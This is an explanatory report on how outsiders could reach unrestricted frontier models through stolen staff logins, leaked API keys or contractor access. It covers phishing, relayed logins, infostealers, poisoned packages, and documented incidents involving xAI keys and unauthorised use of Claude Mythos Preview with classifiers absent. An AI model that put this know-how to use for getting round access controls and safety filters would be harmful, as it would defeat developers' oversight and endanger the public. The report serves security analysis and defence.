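# Stolen employee credentials as a route to unrestricted frontier models

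## Model safeguards and what staff versions leave out

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop these models and sell access to them, mostly as chat assistants and as services that other firms build into their software. Public use is restricted. A model will explain how vaccines work but refuse to help someone culture a dangerous virus, and separate filters block some requests it might otherwise answer.

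Some of the companies' employees and contractors use versions with fewer of these restrictions, and some use unreleased models. An outsider who takes over one of their logins, keys or laptops may be able to use the same versions. Access theft is the use of a model on its developer's servers through an identity, key or device that the user has no right to use, whereas in weight theft the attacker copies the model out of the developer's control. What a thief gains from a staff account depends on its restrictions, which vary a good deal between internal versions.

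### How a hosted model answers a request

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Later training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough specialised chips can run the model privately and train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing requests. Partly for this reason, developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests over the internet.

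When a customer types a question into a chat app, the app sends the text to a model endpoint, the network address where the model accepts requests. The app also sends a credential, which is anything that proves an identity to a computer system. A person's browser usually sends a session token, a string that the site issues after login, while a program sends an API key, a secret string that belongs to an account. The server checks the credential and looks up which models the account can use, how many requests it can make, and which filters apply.

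The server then puts a system prompt in front of the customer's words. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as text that defines the model's role and guides its behaviour towards the user. The model generates its answer a small piece at a time, computing each piece from the weights and all the text so far. The server sends the customer the resulting text but gives them no access to the weights.

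Access theft exploits the initial check, which confirms that a credential is valid but not who is holding it. A stolen session token or key therefore gives access to everything its owner's account can reach, unless another control blocks it.

### The layers between a user and a harmful answer

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the usual safeguards on models that outsiders can use: training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and restrictions on use.

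In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, until it also declines similar requests that were not among the examples. This training changes the model's weights, so any copy of the trained model also has the refusals. Users can sometimes get around them with a jailbreak, a wording or trick that leads a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Examples include role-play and splitting a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts.

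Blocking classifiers are separate models meant to catch some of the harmful requests and answers that other safeguards miss. They read the request, the answer or both, and block those in forbidden categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, lists real-time classifiers against chemical and biological weapons requests. It also lists "access controls for classifier guard exemptions", which means some approved users are exempt from the classifiers by design.

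On some of Anthropic's models, a flagged request leads to a more restricted response rather than an outright block. This happens to legitimate users often enough to matter commercially. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said that its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Those figures measure how often customers run into the filters, not how well the filters withstand an attacker. Anthropic concluded from internal and external testing in June 2026 that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", though this is the developer's assessment of its own product.

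Account monitoring works more slowly than real-time classifiers. In one of its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic lists offline monitoring alongside these classifiers, access controls and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Offline monitoring means reviewing stored conversations, and it can detect a pattern that no single request reveals, such as one account asking for every step of a dangerous procedure over several weeks. When reviewers find misuse, the company can ban the account, but the user keeps any answers already received. Longterm Wiki summarises an August 2025 report in which Anthropic described misuse it had detected and the enforcement actions that followed.

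Refusal training is the only one of these layers stored in the model's weights. The others run on the developer's servers, where an administrator can switch them on for one account and off for another. For example, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both released in the summer of 2026, as "two configurations" of one new model. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), they have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifier coverage and Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Two people whose accounts have different permissions can send the same question to the same model and get different results.

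### Four versions that staff may use

Developers relax these layers for their own staff because, according to Kwon and Casper, the company controls the environment and knows its users, so it accepts more risk in return for a more useful tool. How far it relaxes them depends on the work.

Much staff work requires only the released model with all its safeguard layers in place. An employee who drafts letters with the public product has no more capability than a paying subscriber.

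If an unreleased model has the usual refusals, its value to an outsider lies in what it can do. Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Early signs in training suggested very strong capabilities, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review looked for signs that the model might damage the company's own systems, not at what an intruder might do with it. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and gave outside access only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

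These head starts vary in length. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think the gap has since shortened. They point to GPT-5, which an outside tester had for three weeks before launch, but add that OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Some models are never released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the improvement is noticeable but smaller than the one Mythos Preview brought, and Anthropic intends to keep the model for internal use. Staff and contractor accounts may be the only ones with access to such a model.

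Unfiltered access means using a model with its blocking classifiers switched off. The model has still been trained to refuse some requests and may do so. Testers need this access to find out how well the model's own refusals hold up without a filter, and researchers in biology or security need it because their legitimate questions trigger the classifiers. Some people who are not employees also have such access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors whose conversations ran without the biological filters. OpenAI gave vetted cyber defenders an alternate GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so that they could hunt for bugs and study malicious software, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

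A helpful-only model leaves out the most safeguards. Its developer trains it to comply with every request, including harmful ones, so a user has no refusals to get around. Anthropic writes that the helpful-only version of Mythos Preview "does not include any safeguards". Developers use such models to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, and red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, use them to probe for the worst case. If a tester asks an ordinary model for help with a weapon and gets a poor answer, the model may be unable to help or may be refusing, and the two call for very different precautions.

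In one experiment, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview by giving biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The participants had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The groups were small, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Because such trials take a long time, Anthropic used a version from an earlier stage of training, which it judged from automated tests to match the released model in the relevant capabilities. This matters for access theft because it suggests that the helpful-only version was no weaker than the released model in biology.

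| Version | Refusal training | Blocking classifiers | Monitoring of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, as customers get it | Present | Present | Present |
| Unreleased model with the usual refusals | Present, though the model may be unfinished | Varies by company | Depends on internal logging |
| Model with classifiers off | Present | Missing | Depends on internal logging |
| Helpful-only model | Missing | Normally missing | Depends on internal logging |

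A single model can fit more than one row. Before Mythos Preview was announced, its helpful-only version was newer than anything on the market and did not refuse requests, a combination that would be worth the most to a thief.

The last column is the least certain. Monitoring of customers does not automatically cover employees, so the company has to build a separate internal system. According to ai.rud.is's reading of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which evidently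 could still happen.

Staff accounts can also differ from customer accounts in ways other than refusals. Kwon and Casper describe internal users who can rewrite the system prompt, adjust the model's behavioural guidelines or change which tools it connects to, and internal models that can read private code and launch training runs. Stix and colleagues add that some organisations seem to let internal users fine-tune models (train them a little further on new examples), which produces variants that are hard to track. Such a variant may no longer refuse some requests that the original model would, and its maker may not have checked for this.

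### Who can reach them

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describe three groups of people who might have access to an internal model. The widest is the whole company, possibly including contractors, depending on their contracts and confidentiality agreements. The second is limited to selected teams or projects, chosen for expertise, seniority or security clearance, and can include government partners and outside red-teamers. The narrowest is a few individuals, such as the chief executive or the board. Stix and colleagues also mention AI systems as users, since one model may call on another.

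A 2025 account of how internal systems differ from public ones calls itself "speculative" because outsiders have so little insight into either the systems or the rules around them. Its view that internal versions could run with fewer safeguards was an intuition at the time.

Firmer evidence has since come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), which collects AI companies' answers to a questionnaire. Two companies said they restrict helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and grant access for a limited time. OpenAI referred to its published safety framework instead of ticking a box. Only one company ticked the option for requiring misuse safeguards that run while the model is answering, as a condition of broad internal use. Another replied that its safeguards depend on the product and the type of harm, and one answered that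 it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. Nobody audited these answers for the questionnaire, but they suggest that practice differs widely.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview went into "widespread internal use", which sounds close to Apollo's whole-company group. Helpful-only access looks more like Apollo's selected-teams group, at least at the two companies that described their rules, but it still extends beyond a research team. For its biological tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a helpful-only version to more than a dozen expert red-teamers and the twelve participants of the virus trial, each of whom needed some way to log in.

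No developer appears to publish how many of its staff have helpful-only access, though companies can share information about internal use when they choose to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies use them. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger from AI agents acting on their own, which depends less on how many people have a login.

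In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are and what tiers of access exist. However, they leave this item out of their shortlist of four disclosures to make first. Delaney and colleagues want separate counts of the employees and contractors who can use versions with reduced safety filters, including helpful-only models. They want these counts sent to regulators in a confidential annex rather than published, because details of a company's defences against insiders could help a malicious insider.

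## How outsiders obtain a staff member's access

A case counts as access theft only if the model stays on its developer's servers and the user has no right to the identity, key or device used to reach it. Because the model stays on those servers, a developer that discovers access theft can cancel the login. It can't retrieve the copied file after weight theft.

Jailbreaking a model from one's own account isn't access theft, because the user has a right to the account. Someone who steals an account with access to a helpful-only model may not need a jailbreak.

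In insider misuse, an employee or contractor abuses access the company gave them. Delaney and colleagues include staff who collude with foreign governments or criminal groups, but exclude outsiders who act without inside help. They reason that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. That may be right for weight theft, but the comparison is different for access theft. Anyone can open an account and use the public model with its safeguards, while a staff login may give access to a version without them. Stix and colleagues exclude misuse and focus on AI systems escaping control and on unchecked accumulation of power. Both studies therefore largely leave out outsiders with stolen staff logins.

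A stolen customer key fits the wording of the definition, but it gives access only to what the customer could use, normally the released model with its filters running. The thief mostly gains use of the model at the customer's expense. Stealing the access of an employee, a contractor or an outside tester is more serious because that access may include other versions of the model.

### Cases on the boundary

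An employee may sell a login to an outsider. The employee was allowed to use the login but not to pass it on, so the sale involves both insider misuse by the employee and access theft by the buyer. This is harder to catch than an ordinary theft because the account's owner, who is usually well placed to notice strange activity, has a reason to keep quiet and can even approve login prompts for the buyer.

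A contractor who uses their own authorized login to reach a model outside their assignment is committing insider misuse, not access theft. The server accepts the request because the company set the permissions too widely or relied on a written rule that its systems didn't enforce. It would be access theft if the contractor borrowed a colleague's login or used a key that someone had left in a shared folder.

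Malware that sends requests from an employee's unlocked laptop is access theft, even if nobody has stolen a password, because the attacker has no right to use the device. This is true even if the employee is at the keyboard. Such requests are difficult for defenders to deal with because they come from a genuine account on the expected machine, in a session that the employee opened properly.

Fraudulent hiring is harder to classify. According to Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, a news summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual breach study, North Korean groups used around 15,000 stolen identities to pass technical interviews and get remote jobs. The workers operated through "laptop farms" run by local accomplices. At an AI developer, such a worker would use a login the company had issued to them under someone else's name. Strictly, this meets the definition of access theft, since the worker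 has no right to the identity. But the company would have to detect them as it would an insider, because the account has no genuine user whose habits it could compare with theirs.

### How often breaches begin with a stolen login

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Excluding breaches that came from staff errors or insider misuse, attackers started by abusing a credential in 13% of cases, down from 22% in the previous edition. Part of the drop comes from a new category for pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone in a live conversation. Without that category, the credential figure would have been 16%. Pretexting was the first step in 6% of cases and phishing in 16%. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 31%.

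Phishing and pretexting often end with the victim giving up a login, so the 13% understates the role of credentials. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, which is the more useful figure for access theft because an attacker who enters through a software flaw may still need an employee's session to send a request to a model. Stolen credentials had featured in about one-third of breaches over ten years, according to a member of the Verizon team quoted in 2024 by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

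In North America, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, Verizon found that 20% of breaches began with credential abuse and 12% with phishing. Insider misuse accounted for just under 4% of breaches worldwide, and the most common motive was convenience, as when employees email company files to themselves to work from home. Some insider cases probably go unnoticed because the person is using access the company gave them.

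These figures are all shares of past breaches, so they don't give the chance that a particular company will be breached. They also come mostly from ordinary businesses. Even in the information sector, which includes software publishers, money was a motive in 84% of breaches and espionage in 16%. A group that wants an unrestricted model may choose different methods from one that wants a ransom.

### What the attacker holds

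A stolen credential may not be enough to use an unrestricted model. The company may check whether the request comes from a company laptop and through its network, and may ask for a fresh login before opening a sensitive system. The server then checks whether the account has permission to use the model. At the two companies that restrict helpful-only models to approved applicants, most stolen staff logins wouldn't open such a model straight away. If the account has permission, the only safeguards left are the refusals, filters and monitoring that cover that version of the model.

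Developers publish little about which of these checks they apply to their internal models, so the table lists what is typical of corporate systems.

| What the attacker holds | How long it usually works | Checks that may still stop a request |
|---|---|---|
| A password alone | Until the owner or the company changes it | One-time code or hardware key, device and network checks, model permissions |
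| A session token | Hours to weeks, unless the company revokes it sooner | Device and network checks, a fresh login for sensitive systems, model permissions |
| An API key | Until it expires or someone revokes it; some keys have no expiry date | Network restrictions, limits on what the key can reach |
| Control of a staff laptop | Until someone removes the malware or cuts the laptop off | A fresh login for sensitive systems, model permissions, monitoring |
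| The login of an employee who cooperates | Until the company finds out or the employee leaves | Device and network checks, model permissions, monitoring |

An outsider with a stolen API key faces the fewest checks because API keys are meant for programs, which can't type in a one-time code or touch a hardware key. An outsider with a stolen session token faces the next fewest, since the employee has already passed the login checks.

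### Phishing and relayed logins

In its simplest form, phishing is a message that persuades someone to open a malicious file, which gives the attacker control of their laptop, or to type their password into a fake page, which gives the attacker their login.

Companies test their staff with harmless imitations of these messages. In the median email test that Verizon examined, 1.4% of recipients clicked, which would be about 14 people in a company of 1,000. The median was closer to 2% in tests by phone and text message, but Verizon had data on only 35 of those campaigns, compared with 8,395 by email. Clicking alone doesn't give the attacker a login, but the attacker can write to many employees and may need to fool only one with the right permissions.

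Pretexting takes more effort and is harder to train against. In a common version described by Verizon, the attacker signs an employee up for a flood of spam, then poses as the help desk in a chat message and offers to fix the problem. The employee shares their screen, and the attacker takes control of the computer. The attacker often uses a remote-support tool that the company has approved, so security software has no malicious code to find.

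Many companies require a one-time code as well as a password, which makes a stolen password much less useful. A relayed login gets around the code requirement. The victim lands on a copy of the company's login page, and the attacker's server immediately passes everything the victim types, including the code, to the real page. The real site receives a correct login and issues a session token. The attacker keeps the token and no longer needs the code, which typically expires within a minute or so.

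SpyCloud writes in *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* that multi-factor authentication, which requires a password plus some further proof, "protects only the login event". SpyCloud sells protection against stolen credentials, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the claim follows from how session tokens work. Its examples from 2025 include device code phishing, where the victim enters a code on the genuine site and so approves a login on the attacker's device. Hardware-bound login stops attackers from relaying a login through a fake page, because the key works only with the genuine site's address.

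OpenAI reported in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based in China, had tried and failed to phish its employees at their personal and corporate email addresses. The group posed as a ChatGPT user asking for customer support. The malware attached to the emails would have let the attackers take screenshots and copy data, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024).

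SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI employees gave it no access to a model, and as far as OpenAI could tell, they never reached a work inbox. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed had been targeted and found that existing controls had blocked the messages. Those controls don't cover personal inboxes, and neither does OpenAI's statement about blocked delivery. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a tip in May 2024 from a source whose security team had watched SweetSpecter send the emails. OpenAI believed this was the first time the group had been publicly identified as targeting a US AI company. Its earlier known targets were political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

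A suspected foreign espionage group targeted OpenAI's staff in one failed attempt, and the company that stopped it reported the case. Companies have more reason to publish attacks they blocked than attacks that worked, so the case shows that the group was interested in OpenAI's staff but not how often such groups succeed.

### Logins for sale, paid insiders and leaked keys

An attacker can also buy a stolen login. Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords and browser cookies, including session tokens, from an infected computer. The thieves sell this data in files called logs, often in bulk and without knowing much about the people in them. The infected computer can be an employee's home computer, because people check work accounts from personal devices and let the browser save the password.

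Larger organisations in Verizon's data had around 20 credential leaks in a year, and small ones had a median of seven. When Verizon compared leaks with a list of ransomware victims, 27% of the victims had no known leak in the year before. Half of the rest had one in the 95 days before the attackers named them publicly. The timing suggests that criminals use leaked credentials, but it doesn't prove that any particular leak led to an attack, because large companies leak credentials fairly often anyway.

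Other criminals, called initial access brokers, break into companies and sell access to them. Verizon found that they typically asked about $700 for an ordinary user's access and about $1,300 for an administrator's. They mostly sell connections to company networks, such as logins for a VPN (an encrypted link that lets staff work from outside the office). A buyer would still have to find the model endpoint and an account with permission to use it. A seller who knew that a login opened an unreleased model would presumably ask for much more, but sellers of bulk logs may not know and could sell such a login at an ordinary price.

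The credentials in a log also go stale. The employee may have changed the password since the theft, and the session token may have expired. A broker can sell fresher access, usually at a higher price.

A bribed employee can log in again whenever the buyer asks. The breach data have no separate rate for bribery, but Verizon describes espionage groups that approach a company's employees with job offers to get inside information, or ask them to fix code that contains malware. An employee who shares information in response to a job offer may know that they are giving something away, while one who is asked to fix code probably thinks it is a technical interview.

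An outsider can blackmail an employee instead of paying them. One organization that contributed to Verizon's study monitors almost 270,000 work computers. It found that about 1 in 500 employees had opened material on a work device that an outsider could use against them, such as extremist or exploitative content. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have about ten such employees. Few of them would likely have access to unrestricted models, and Verizon has no count of how many employees outsiders coerce.

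Employees sometimes publish a key by accident, as happened at xAI. Programmers may write an API key into a program while testing it, then forget the key is there when they upload the program to a public site. Anyone who finds the key can send requests with it. The company has to revoke the key, because deleting the file doesn't help much. Sites that host code usually keep earlier versions, and someone may already have copied the key. In Verizon's data, developers, system administrators and ordinary users are among the groups that most often cause accidental breaches, though those breaches involve many kinds of mistakes besides leaked keys.

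What an outsider can do with a leaked key depends on the restrictions the company placed on it. If the key works only from inside the company's network, an outsider can't use it without finding another way into that network.

### Poisoned software and staff devices

Programmers usually install packages, ready-made code that other people maintain, and those packages often install others. If an attacker adds malware to a popular package, the malware can run on the computer of everyone who installs that version, usually with that person's permissions. It can copy the passwords, tokens and keys on the machine, or send requests from there using the employee's open session.

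In May 2026, malware of this kind reached OpenAI. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* that a hacking group called TeamPCP hijacked an automated build service's identity tokens and spread its malware through trusted releases of TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. Sharma counts 84 malicious versions across 42 packages in *The OpenAI TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier incident evidence*. Programmers had no obvious reason to distrust these versions because they came through TanStack's own release system.

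OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware infected two employees' devices. Through those devices, the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open and took a limited amount of credential material. The same repositories held signing certificates, which prove that an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace the certificates and ask all its Mac users to update their apps. Nothing in the account suggests that either employee was unusually senior.

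OpenAI isolated the affected systems and identities, ended user sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. These separate steps were necessary because removing malware from a laptop doesn't disable a key the attacker has already copied, and changing a password doesn't always end an open session. OpenAI also temporarily restricted code deployment and hired an outside forensics firm.

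After an earlier incident involving Axios, a JavaScript library, OpenAI had begun to introduce new settings, including one that blocks a new package version until it has been public for a minimum period, so that others have time to discover malware in it. The two infected devices didn't yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the stolen credentials or that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property. Customers' passwords and API keys were safe. However, the company didn't say what the stolen credentials gave access to and didn't mention internal models, so it is unclear whether any of the credentials worked at a model endpoint before OpenAI replaced them. There is no public evidence that the attackers reached a model.

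## Recorded cases of leaked keys and unauthorised use

In a few other incidents, a key or a contractor's credentials did give access to models that the public couldn't use. Two involved keys to models made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The people who held the keys published them by accident, and there is no proof that a stranger ever used them. In another, in April 2026, people without permission used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

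### An xAI employee's key on GitHub

In early 2025, a member of xAI's technical staff left an API key in a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 1 May that anyone who found the key could have used it to query xAI's private models during the previous two months.

GitGuardian, a company that scans code for exposed keys, found that the employee's key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. They included an unreleased version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and a research version still in development. Judging by names such as "tweet-rejector", others seem to have been used for internal tasks. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian thought xAI had fine-tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and some on data from Tesla, both Musk's companies.

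Many of the sixty models may have been of little use to an attacker. A model that screens social media posts, as tweet-rejector presumably did, wouldn't help anyone write malware. An unreleased general-purpose Grok might, but KrebsOnSecurity doesn't compare it with the public versions or report that any of the sixty models was helpful-only or ran without filters. The key may therefore have given an outsider access to different models, but not to ones with weaker safeguards.

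The models trained on company data posed another risk. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicised the leak, warned that they might reveal details of internal work at xAI, Twitter or SpaceX. Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, so someone with the key could question them about unpublished projects. There was also some concern about government records, because Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was feeding them into AI tools at the time and, according to Reuters, relied heavily on Grok. Caturegli saw no indication that the key gave access to any federal data.

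Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, said an attacker could tweak the model for their own purposes or try to plant code in the supply chain. GitGuardian's business is finding leaked keys, so it has an interest in making them sound dangerous. It described the key to xAI as giving permission to send requests. Changing a model or its code would normally take further permissions, and KrebsOnSecurity reports no evidence that this key had them.

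GitGuardian's scanner detected the key and sent the employee an automatic warning on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later. By then Caturegli had posted about the leak on LinkedIn, and GitGuardian's researchers had seen his post and found that their system had already sent a warning. GitGuardian then wrote to xAI's security team, which told it to report the problem through the company's bug bounty programme. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub.

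The March warning went to the employee who had leaked the key, and there is no sign that anyone else at xAI knew of it before the end of April. The employee didn't answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions, so it is unclear whether they ignored the warning or never saw it. GitGuardian could tell that the key was still valid, so xAI's servers evidently accepted it from outside the company's network.

KrebsOnSecurity doesn't mention xAI cancelling the key, so anyone who had already copied it may have been able to keep using it after 30 April.

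It is not publicly known whether a stranger used the key. GitGuardian found it by automatic scanning, and criminals can scan the same public pages, so two months was ample time for someone else to find it. Proof of misuse would have to come from xAI's records, such as requests in the employee's name from unfamiliar places, and xAI didn't respond to KrebsOnSecurity.

### A second xAI key, from a government employee

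About ten weeks later, another key to xAI's models appeared online. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 14 July that Marko Elez, a 25-year-old employee of DOGE, had accidentally published it over the weekend. The key let anyone interact directly with more than four dozen of xAI's language models.

Elez worked for the government. A developer can train its own staff to keep keys out of public code, but it has less control over outsiders who hold keys to its models. Elez also had access to sensitive databases at the Social Security Administration, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. That access was separate from the xAI key, but it was why his carelessness with the key made news.

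This key had been public for days when the press reported it, compared with two months for the earlier one. The count of models may include some that xAI already offered to customers, and it is unclear how many had no safeguards. As in the spring, the evidence shows that the key would have worked for anyone, but does not show that anyone misused it.

In the second leak, in July, a single key still gave access to dozens of models, which suggests that xAI hadn't changed much about how it issued keys. After the first leak, it could have limited each key to the few models its holder needed, so that another accident would expose less.

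### A Discord group reaches Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited outside access to Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme with eleven named partners and around 40 other organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group outside the programme had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models. Its members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

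The demonstration is good evidence that the group had the model when it met the reporter. The evidence of how the group had used the model before then is weaker, because it seems to come mostly from the group itself.

The group needed a working credential and the model's address to send the model a request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, writes that one member worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic and that the group got in partly through this person's access. The group guessed the address from the pattern Anthropic had used to name the locations of earlier models.

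Knowing the model's address shouldn't have been enough to use it without permission. Either the contractor's permissions already covered Mythos Preview, perhaps because they covered every model on the vendor's system, or nothing checked them. The press accounts don't make clear which. The Next Web blames the vendor's security as much as Anthropic's control over its models. But Anthropic presumably decided which models its vendors could reach, and it could have kept Mythos Preview off their systems.

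The group knew the naming pattern from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. A hacking group called TeamPCP had compromised LiteLLM, and another group, Lapsus$, then used it to get into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Most attention went to the recruits' personal information, but Mercor also handles data from AI developers.

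In the press accounts, the Mercor data helped the hackers guess where Mythos Preview was, but they got in through the contractor's access. None of this means that they stole a login to the model from Mercor. The people who compromised LiteLLM probably didn't know that their work would help strangers find an Anthropic model. TeamPCP was also behind the poisoned TanStack packages that reached OpenAI in May.

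Once inside, the group used the model regularly. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* repeats Bloomberg's finding that the group was "building simple websites", which hardly requires a model of this kind. The group described its motive as curiosity. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) gives another reason: the members avoided cybersecurity tasks to make detection less likely. Both explanations may be true. If the second is, monitoring for dangerous requests would have caught little, and Anthropic would have needed to notice that unauthorised people were sending ordinary requests.

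Someone else with the same access could have done real damage. The Next Web reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to look for serious software flaws overnight and found complete, working exploits in the morning. A member of the Discord group with no more training might have done the same, unless filters or the model's refusals prevented it. The press accounts don't mention whether filters were running.

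A member of the group also claimed that it could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Tech Brew and ETV Bharat both report this as a claim, and neither mentions a demonstration. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Anthropic said this early in its investigation, when it may not have found much evidence of any kind.

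David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also argued that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. His first argument is plausible in general but fits this case poorly, because the group got in through an Anthropic contractor, not a Glasswing partner. His second is a guess, since he offered no evidence for it, though a capable intelligence service could probably do what a group of hobbyists did.

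### Anthropic's account in August

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. According to The Next Web's article on the report, Anthropic received an outside tip in April. The company then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers write and rate answers for training, had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work.

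The route stayed open for several weeks. Mythos Preview, one of the models it exposed, could be reached for roughly two of those weeks, with no biological classifiers blocking requests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the contractors' requests ran through the vendor environment, not the production API that Anthropic's customers use.

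The contractors may not have had to do anything to avoid the classifiers, which were probably already absent from the platform they used. Traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms ran without classifiers for eleven months, until April 2026, and The Next Web places the stolen key on those same platforms.

thezvi describes the contractors' conversations as unrestricted, which could suggest a helpful-only model. The other two accounts don't support that. They mention missing classifiers but not missing refusal training, so Mythos Preview may well have gone on declining some requests by itself. The accounts are also silent on cybersecurity filters, although the model's cyber skills were the main reason for restricting it.

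Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of receiving a tip from outside the company and closed the route the same day. When the tip arrived, the contractors had already been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. None of the three accounts mentions an earlier alarm at Anthropic.

According to The Next Web, the contractors took no model weights, reached no customer data and didn't get into Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the contractors' conversation logs and judged the risk to be low, thezvi reports. Outsiders can't repeat that review, but it makes the evidence better than in the xAI cases, where the company published no review.

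thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons and worries far more about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. rud.is explains that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the new model gets noticeably better at high-risk work. A program that held 30 conversations an hour would pass 10,000 in two weeks. The contractors therefore had enough time, but there is no public figure for how much they used the model and no evidence that they trained anything on its answers.

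### Whether the two accounts describe one incident

None of the three accounts of the Risk Report mentions Bloomberg or the Discord group in describing the contractors. The case for a single incident therefore rests on the similarities between the stories. Both involve someone working for a contractor and access to Mythos Preview in April through a vendor's environment. Bloomberg's report appeared 14 days after the group said it had gained access, which matches Anthropic's "roughly two weeks". A reporter's request for comment would also count as an outside tip. The member who boasted of other unreleased models may have been telling the truth, since the contractors' key gave access to several models.

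The methods sound different, but they could be parts of a single method in which a flaw in the platform supplied the key and the guess supplied the address. It is harder to reconcile the accounts of who was involved. Anthropic describes a few contractors, whereas Bloomberg describes one contractor and an unstated number of friends. Tom's Hardware reports that the contractor gave colleagues access to the model, which would bring the two versions closer.

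Bloomberg's article reported that the group still had access, but it also included Anthropic's reply. If Bloomberg's inquiry was the tip and Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes, the group should have lost the model at about the time Anthropic replied. Both accounts can be true if the group gave the live demonstration before Bloomberg contacted Anthropic. Otherwise, the group had another way in, or these were separate incidents.

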